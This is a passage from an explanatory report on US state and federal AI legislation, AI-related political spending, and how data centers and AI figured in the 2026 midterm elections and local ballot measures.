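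Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813, which he wrote, as a "voluntary flexible framework" (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Illinois had gone further in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). California's laws could still matter if they produce competent auditors, since mandatory audits are of little use without them.

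The workplace laws of September 30 are more demanding. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline someone, and requires human oversight and corroborating evidence (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). Other laws require employers to tell workers when AI has caused a mass layoff. They also ban workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms and forbid employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains. Health care professionals must keep the final decision about a patient's care.

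*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions got seven of the nine bills on their list. Newsom vetoed the other two, one that would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI and one that would have protected health workers from retaliation for refusing to follow an AI recommendation. The legislature had also weakened SB 947 before it reached him. The bill lost its appeals process, its coverage of contractors and workers' right to sue to make an employer comply, according to an earlier version of Johnson's story, *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). A worker wrongly fired by an algorithm will therefore depend heavily on the state to enforce the law. Gonzalez said SB 947 "should be a stronger bill" but welcomed it.

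Newsom's presidential ambitions may explain the timing, but they don't explain everything he signed. He also approved rules requiring companies that make synthetic genes to check who their customers are and what they are ordering, though no union had made that a condition of its support.

### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado began by regulating how AI is used. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered systems that made or substantially influenced important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined to include unintended unequal effects.

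Suppose a landlord used software to screen tenants. Under the act, a landlord large enough to face its full requirements would have needed a program to manage the risk of discrimination and a yearly assessment of the software's effects. Applicants would have had a right to know the software was in use. Rejected applicants could have asked why, corrected wrong information and appealed, with a person reviewing the decision where feasible. Only the state attorney general could have enforced the act.

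Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but told legislators he had reservations. He worried about the cost to the state's technology industry and objected to regulating discriminatory results regardless of intent. He asked the legislature to revise the act before it took effect and said he would prefer a national law. A year later he supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked the act. Legislators couldn't agree on a revision, and in August 2025 they delayed the act until June 2026.

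Civil rights groups wanted to keep the original duties because people often can't tell that an algorithm has discriminated against them. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, while the company can compare thousands. Software that learns from past decisions can also reproduce past discrimination without anyone intending it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has backed a federal bill from Senator Ed Markey that would likewise require companies to test such systems before and after using them.

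Businesses answered that discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was already illegal. They found the act vague, especially about when software becomes a "substantial factor" in a decision. Small firms would have had to assess products they bought from others and couldn't inspect, and startups would have needed lawyers before they had many customers.

Both sides can cite a lawsuit in California. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, after more than 100 employers that used it had rejected him. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants nationwide. Existing law can evidently apply to an AI vendor. But Mythe case came only after Mobley had been rejected many times, and two years after he sued, no court had decided whether the software discriminated. The civil rights groups have the better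 argument about detecting discrimination. The businesses' complaint about cost is strongest for small firms, and the legislature could have addressed much of it by requiring developers to do more of the testing.

In May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act before it took effect. The new law removed the duty of care, the risk programs and the yearly assessments. It kept notice to the people affected, explanations of unfavorable decisions, and the chance to correct data and ask for human review. Those rights help someone who already suspects a mistake, but they do much less to reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants, which was the main purpose of the assessments.

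### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill to regulate frontier AI models, in June 2025, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

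Governors of New York often sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it the following year, and Hochul used this practice to rewrite much of the RAISE Act. She first proposed replacing it with text close to California's SB 53. Her December 2025 agreement with legislators dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and applied the law to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as California does for its heaviest duties. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and gained a new state office to oversee the developers.

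More than 150 parents had written to Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged, and critics saw the rewrite as a concession to industry lobbying. The bill had earlier drawn criticism from Anthropic, a company that supports regulation. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, warned in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller firms, which Bores disputed. Hochul defended the final version as a common standard for the two leading technology states, and Bores presented it as stronger than California's law.

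Both descriptions are accurate, but the ban on release was the only part of the bill that could have stopped a company from doing something dangerous. Without it, New York has a disclosure law, though a faster and better-staffed one.

### Who should write the rules?

Supporters of federal preemption argue that one large state can set rules for the whole country, because developers sell the same model in every state, and that fifty sets of rules would be hardest on startups. Even companies that accept state regulation make a similar argument. When Newsom signed SB 53, Clark praised the law but told KQED that federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations."

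Opponents of a moratorium share Warren and Markey's objection that Congress has little to replace the state laws with. They also argue that a moratorium would give companies less reason to accept a federal law, since they would already have the relief they wanted.

The worry about a patchwork of state laws looks exaggerated for frontier models, because Hochul copied much of California's law, although the Illinois audits are a real difference. The worry is more persuasive for rules about how AI is used, where Colorado and California now have different requirements. But states have long had their own employment, insurance and housing laws, and national companies comply with them.

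In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests, because some Republicans were willing to accept a version of it until a compromise between Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn collapsed shortly before the vote. The Democrats' unanimous vote is clearer evidence of opposition, since Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a fellow Democrat, had endorsed the idea.

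Trump then tried to get part of the same result without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. He singled out Colorado's act, claiming that it might force AI models to give false answers. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he also asked for a bill that would. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

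### Jeffries's commission

That December, Hakeem Jeffries also responded, announcing a House Democratic commission on "AI and the innovation economy." He chose Representatives Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina to lead it, and asked them to consult the industry and the relevant committees.

Progressive critics thought the commission was too close to the companies. Gottheimer used to work at Microsoft. In 2022 a political group funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, spent about $1 million supporting Foushee. The commission's defenders could answer that Democrats needed to understand the technology before they regulated it, and that Lieu has a degree in computer science.

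These ties don't reliably predict what each member wants, though they are a fair reason for suspicion. Lieu, for example, has since promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build a human-activated "kill switch" into AI systems. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, included a similar requirement.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives." He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed that the danger was real (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

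Within a day, at least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, had answered Coxon's post with calls for legislation. Beeton collected the responses of the party's possible presidential candidates. Representative Ro Khanna went furthest, calling for oversight hearings, whistleblower protections, and a federal agency to certify models before release. Pete Buttigieg said on television that AI "of course" threatens humanity and called for federal regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation. Senator Chris Murphy wanted a regulatory system that would let research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us," and Pritzker demanded immediate action from Washington and the industry. Newsom signed the two auditing bills the next day, although the legislature had passed them before Coxon resigned.

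Of these proposals, only Khanna's clearly amounts to licensing. Buttigieg's comparison also suggests licensing, since an airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until regulators have certified it. But aviation regulators know a great deal about how aircraft fail, and nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI model is safe. A licensing agency would have to develop such tests while already deciding which models to approve. It would also need to keep the cost of approval from driving out smaller developers, which is especially important to Democrats who want more competition with Big Tech.

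Some Democrats in Congress rejected the warning. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

### What Democrats can do in 2027

Before the election, many House Democrats were already talking about regulating AI in 2027. Representative Joe Morelle of New York wanted it to be among the party's top priorities, and Greg Landsman of Ohio called the task "so straightforward" compared with reducing the deficit. But Democrats' proposals differ on whether AI development should continue, which suggests the task is harder than Landsman described. Lieu's kill switch proposal would let companies keep developing AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas said they would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

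Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu privately suggested one to House leaders. Solender reported in September that the idea had wide support, but Jeffries had not decided and some members feared a clash with existing committees. The senior Democrat who dismissed Coxon's warning liked the proposal because it would spare other committees' staff from learning the subject. Select committees can usually investigate but not send bills to the floor, so the existing committees would still have to write the law unless the House gave the new committee more authority.

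Any law would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, far more than Democrats have. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach him. Trump has largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). In late September he announced that technology leaders had signed a voluntary agreement to "self-police" AI development (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

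Without Trump's support, a Democratic Congress can question AI executives under oath, demand documents from their companies and refuse to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. It could also attach AI rules to a defense or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. Its best chance of passing a broader law is probably a trade with Trump, who wants Congress to override state AI laws and would have to offer something in return. Democrats would then have to decide how strong federal rules must be for them to give up the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

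## What do voters want, and what did the elections show?

By 2026 most voters wanted stricter rules for AI companies and no data center near their homes. Fewer chose a candidate based on these issues, and on Election Day more voters cared about prices and corruption.

### Populist and abundance messages

In May 2025 Demand Progress, which campaigns against corporate power, paid for a poll of 1,200 registered voters on YouGov's platform to compare the two sides' messages. The "abundance" argument was that "bottlenecks" cause the shortage of homes, energy and roads, and that organized groups exploit well-intended regulations to slow things down. The "populist" argument was that big corporations have too much power, block public investment and raise prices.

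In Demand Progress' *Poll Results* (2025), about 56 percent of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who made the populist argument, and 44 percent said the same for the abundance argument. When respondents had to choose between the two, Democrats preferred the populist argument by 59 to 17 percent and independents by 44 to 28, while Republicans preferred abundance by 44 to 25.

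The wording probably helped the populist side. Its argument had an obvious villain, while the abundance argument called for voters to "push back" against community groups and described the regulations as protecting the environment. Demand Progress also tested shorter messages. About 82 percent liked a promise to get money out of politics, break up monopolies and fight corruption, 47 percent liked a promise to reduce regulations, and 72 percent liked a combination of the two, according to *Americans want Populism, Not So-Called "Abundance"* (2025). Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who favors economic populism, called the comparison "a weird juxtaposition" and asked why Democrats couldn't do both, Rascius reported for McClatchy. None of the messages mentioned AI or technology companies, so the poll is weak evidence about either.

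The group's next poll did ask about AI. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on November 24 and 25, 2025, about a bill to stop states from regulating AI. Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025) reports that 70 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose the bill. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that only 8 percent of Democrats, 9 percent of independents and 18 percent of Republicans trusted the companies to "adequately prioritize safety."

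Sixty-one percent of Democrats also said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who backed preemption. That number is less reliable, because few Democrats would vote for a Republican over a bill they had just heard about. Independents' answers also look unsettled, since only 4 percent wanted Democratic leaders to support preemption, but 14 percent said they would be more likely to back a member who did.

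### How wording changes the results

Opposition to data centers grows as they get closer to home. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) describes a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. They split 40 to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. In spring 2026, Gallup asked Americans only about data centers in their own communities and found seven in ten opposed. Gallup's poll therefore can't show that voters want the nationwide halt Sanders has proposed.

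Voters' opinions also depend on how the target is named. In November 2025 the Democratic pollster David Shor measured net favorability, the share of people with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one. The "Magnificent Seven" technology companies, which include Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, averaged +34, while "Big Tech" scored -2. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, takes these figures from a report by Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that wants Democrats to be friendlier to the industry. People may think of a company's products when they hear its name and of its political power when they hear "Big Tech." But one of the seven could be unpopular despite the high average, and the group doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

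Voters also support antitrust more in general than in particular cases. "Break up corporate monopolies" was part of Demand Progress's most popular message, but voters seem less eager to break up a company whose apps they use. In August 2024 Slingshot Strategies, a Democratic firm, asked voters what the FTC should focus on. Saunders reports that 79 percent supported banning hidden fees, but only 29 percent supported suing Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp.

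Support for safety rules is broader. *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) reports a 2026 Navigator Research battleground poll in which 86 percent of voters said it was important for the next Congress to set stricter safety standards for Big Tech.

### The 2025 elections

Democrats first won major races with these arguments in November 2025, when they talked mostly about electricity bills. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after calling on tech companies to pay their "fair share" to strengthen the grid. Mikie Sherrill won in New Jersey while promoting legislation to make data centers help pay for grid improvements. In Georgia, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard unseated two Republicans on the Public Service Commission, which sets utility rates. Fortune (2025) reported that Hubbard had complained of "sweetheart deals" for big tech companies.

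In a Virginia legislative race, John McAuliff attacked data centers for using up farmland and raising utility costs. He became the first Democrat in 30 years to carry his district, according to *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard and Democrats pounce*, a column in the conservative outlet The Blaze.

Virginia and New Jersey had both voted for Harris in 2024, so Democrats might have won there with almost any message. Georgia is better evidence, because Trump had carried the state and the commission's main job is to regulate utilities. But Georgia voters angry about their bills had reason to remove the incumbents whether or not they blamed data centers. The statewide winners also wanted the companies to pay more, as do many abundance supporters.

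### Two networks of AI money

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in 2026, each with one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026).

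Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money go to elections. Neither network represents anti-monopoly progressives, since Public First wants safer AI models and has important backing from a company that builds them.

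Both the pro-industry and pro-regulation networks supported Democrats. Representative Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from pro-industry groups, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, a leader of Jeffries's AI commission, received more than $1 million in support from groups that favor regulation.

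The networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted strict regulation and reward those who didn't. Such a group can influence even politicians it never attacks, because they have little reason to provoke a group that could spend millions against them. Democratic strategists told Winsor that big money and short-term campaign incentives helped explain why party leaders wouldn't confront the industry.

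Published spending totals differ mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stan, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch | $79 million | All AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats, primaries included |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | The two networks' spending in primaries |
| Rouhandeh | Over $29 million | Pro-industry groups' direct spending on candidates, with $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats |

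Rouhandeh's analysis also seems to leave out some candidates who lost their primaries. It lists only Foushee and a Texas Republican as receiving more than $1 million from pro-regulation groups, although Public First spent far more than that on Alex Bores in New York.

### New York's 12th District

Bores, the state assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, for a total of about $23 million. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the total at $21.3 million. Rounding or later filings may explain the difference. By either count, the race accounted for a large share of all AI political spending in 2026.

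Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, another assemblymember, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had helped defeat the candidate it most wanted to stop, but the winner also wanted to regulate its donors. Its spending doesn't explain the result well, since almost two-thirds of the AI money supported Bores. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, including his past work for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. And because both leading candidates promised to make AI safer, the primary couldn't show whether voters preferred that position to one friendlier to the AI industry.

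The industry became more cautious afterward. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The 2026 campaigns

Candidates and their allies spent $173 million on midterm ads about data centers, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation, estimates that $60 million went to Democratic ads about AI and holding tech companies accountable, in 136 races for Congress and governor. The group found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

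In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." WYSU's *Ohio's US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026) noted that both men had changed their positions and that Brown's attacks put him at odds with construction unions. Brown won by about five points. Amy Acton, who won the governor's race, had taken a milder position than a moratorium, saying that data centers should "bring your own energy" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

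Texas Democrats went further. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, had called on him to halt data center approvals until the legislature could meet. James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). But Abbott had already moved closer to the Democrats' position by freezing grid connections that August.

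Leading the Future made its biggest bet on a competitive general election in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those backed by the pro-regulation one. That suggests that Republicans had a bad year more than that voters punished candidates for siding with the industry.

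Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that lawmakers with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. It classifies 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI "boosters." But Republicans generally support data centers more than Democrats do, and Newsweek doesn't say how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters.

Primaries compare candidates from the same party, and their results were mixed. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that William Lawrence beat two more moderate Democrats in Michigan's 7th District after voters kept asking him about data centers. In Wisconsin, Francesca Hong made a data center moratorium central to her campaign for governor and lost the Democratic primary by less than a point. The Intercept (2026) attributed her rise to the issue, but in the last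 days of the race attention shifted to her old posts about Thanksgiving.

Republicans also used the issue. Byron Donalds, their nominee for governor of Florida, spent more than $2 million on a primary ad promising to protect the state from data centers. MPR News (2026) reported in September that six of the nine ads that mentioned data centers in Georgia's race for governor attacked Burt Jones, a Republican who lost his party's runoff.

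### The ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centers. Lundry, who built a tracker of these measures, found that the side favoring restrictions won 46 of 47, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes.

Other counts differ slightly, but all show that nearly all the measures passed. Stanciuc's (2026) article is titled *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that the restrictions lost two of 41. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) gives two figures for the same 47 measures, saying both that all but one passed and that 44 did. Some outlets published before officials had finished counting, and they may have grouped related measures differently. Lundry's count is the most useful because he sorts the measures by type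 and explains the exceptions.

In 13 of the measures, a yes vote would have allowed or endorsed a data center, and voters rejected all 13, so the results don't just reflect a tendency to vote yes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

Procedural rules that didn't mention data centers received less support, averaging 51 percent. The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where 75 percent of 430 voters rejected requiring an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. That result is relevant to abundance supporters because voters who reject data centers don't necessarily want more procedure for everything else.

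The places that voted on data centers don't represent the country. Many measures reached the ballot because residents were already organizing against a project, and a town that welcomed data centers would have little reason to hold a vote. But exit polls by NBC and CBS both found that 76 percent of voters nationally opposed a data center in their community. In the CBS poll, 62 percent of Republicans were opposed.

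### Did AI decide the election?

Polls differ widely on how much data centers mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were at least a major factor in their choice for Congress. In a national TrueDot poll of 1,952 registered voters, only 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue in their vote.

Lundry also describes an experiment in which TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some." TrueDot first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. In that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the poll and had an interest in the lower number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss.

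NBC's question resembles the one that produced the higher number, so its 56 percent is probably too high. The wording would inflate the figures for other issues too, so their ranking is more informative than the percentages. Government corruption came first at 90 percent, followed by the cost of living at 89, the war in Iran at 74 and immigration enforcement at 73. Inflation had been the top issue in YouGov's tracking of voters since 2022, and Pew's polling on priorities likewise put AI well below inflation, immigration and health care.

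Republicans disagreed about why they lost. Vice President JD Vance blamed the Iran war, which 34 percent of voters called crucial to their vote, according to ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026). Bolt (2026), in *Here's What a Review of 50 Midterm Polls Reveals*, blamed the economy instead. Trump was unpopular on almost every issue, and Democrats won in places where data centers were a minor concern. Higher electricity bills were voters' most common worry about data centers, so a Democrat who attacked data centers for raising bills was also campaigning on the cost of living.

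CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data center supported Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so party mattered more to them than data centers did.

Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have paid for these ads unless their own research had shown the ads worked. But Vorland compared ad spending with results and found that Democrats who emphasized data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason, which reports his finding, suggests the message lost its advantage once Republicans adopted it too. Campaigns may also have used the message most in difficult races. Without a comparison of similar candidates in similar districts, neither the ad spending nor Vorland's finding shows how many votes the message won or lost.

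The elections offer better evidence that opposing data centers was politically safe. Brown, Hinojosa and Andrews all won in states that Trump had carried, despite criticism from unions in Ohio and millions of dollars in industry money in South Carolina. The elections offer much less evidence about opposing Big Tech in general, because the ballot measures dealt with land and buildings and the best-known campaigns mostly attacked data centers. Voters may not have connected data centers with Big Tech. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that Climate Power, an advocacy group, said its exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. But in Navigator's poll before the election, 62 percent of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of Big Tech, social media and AI.
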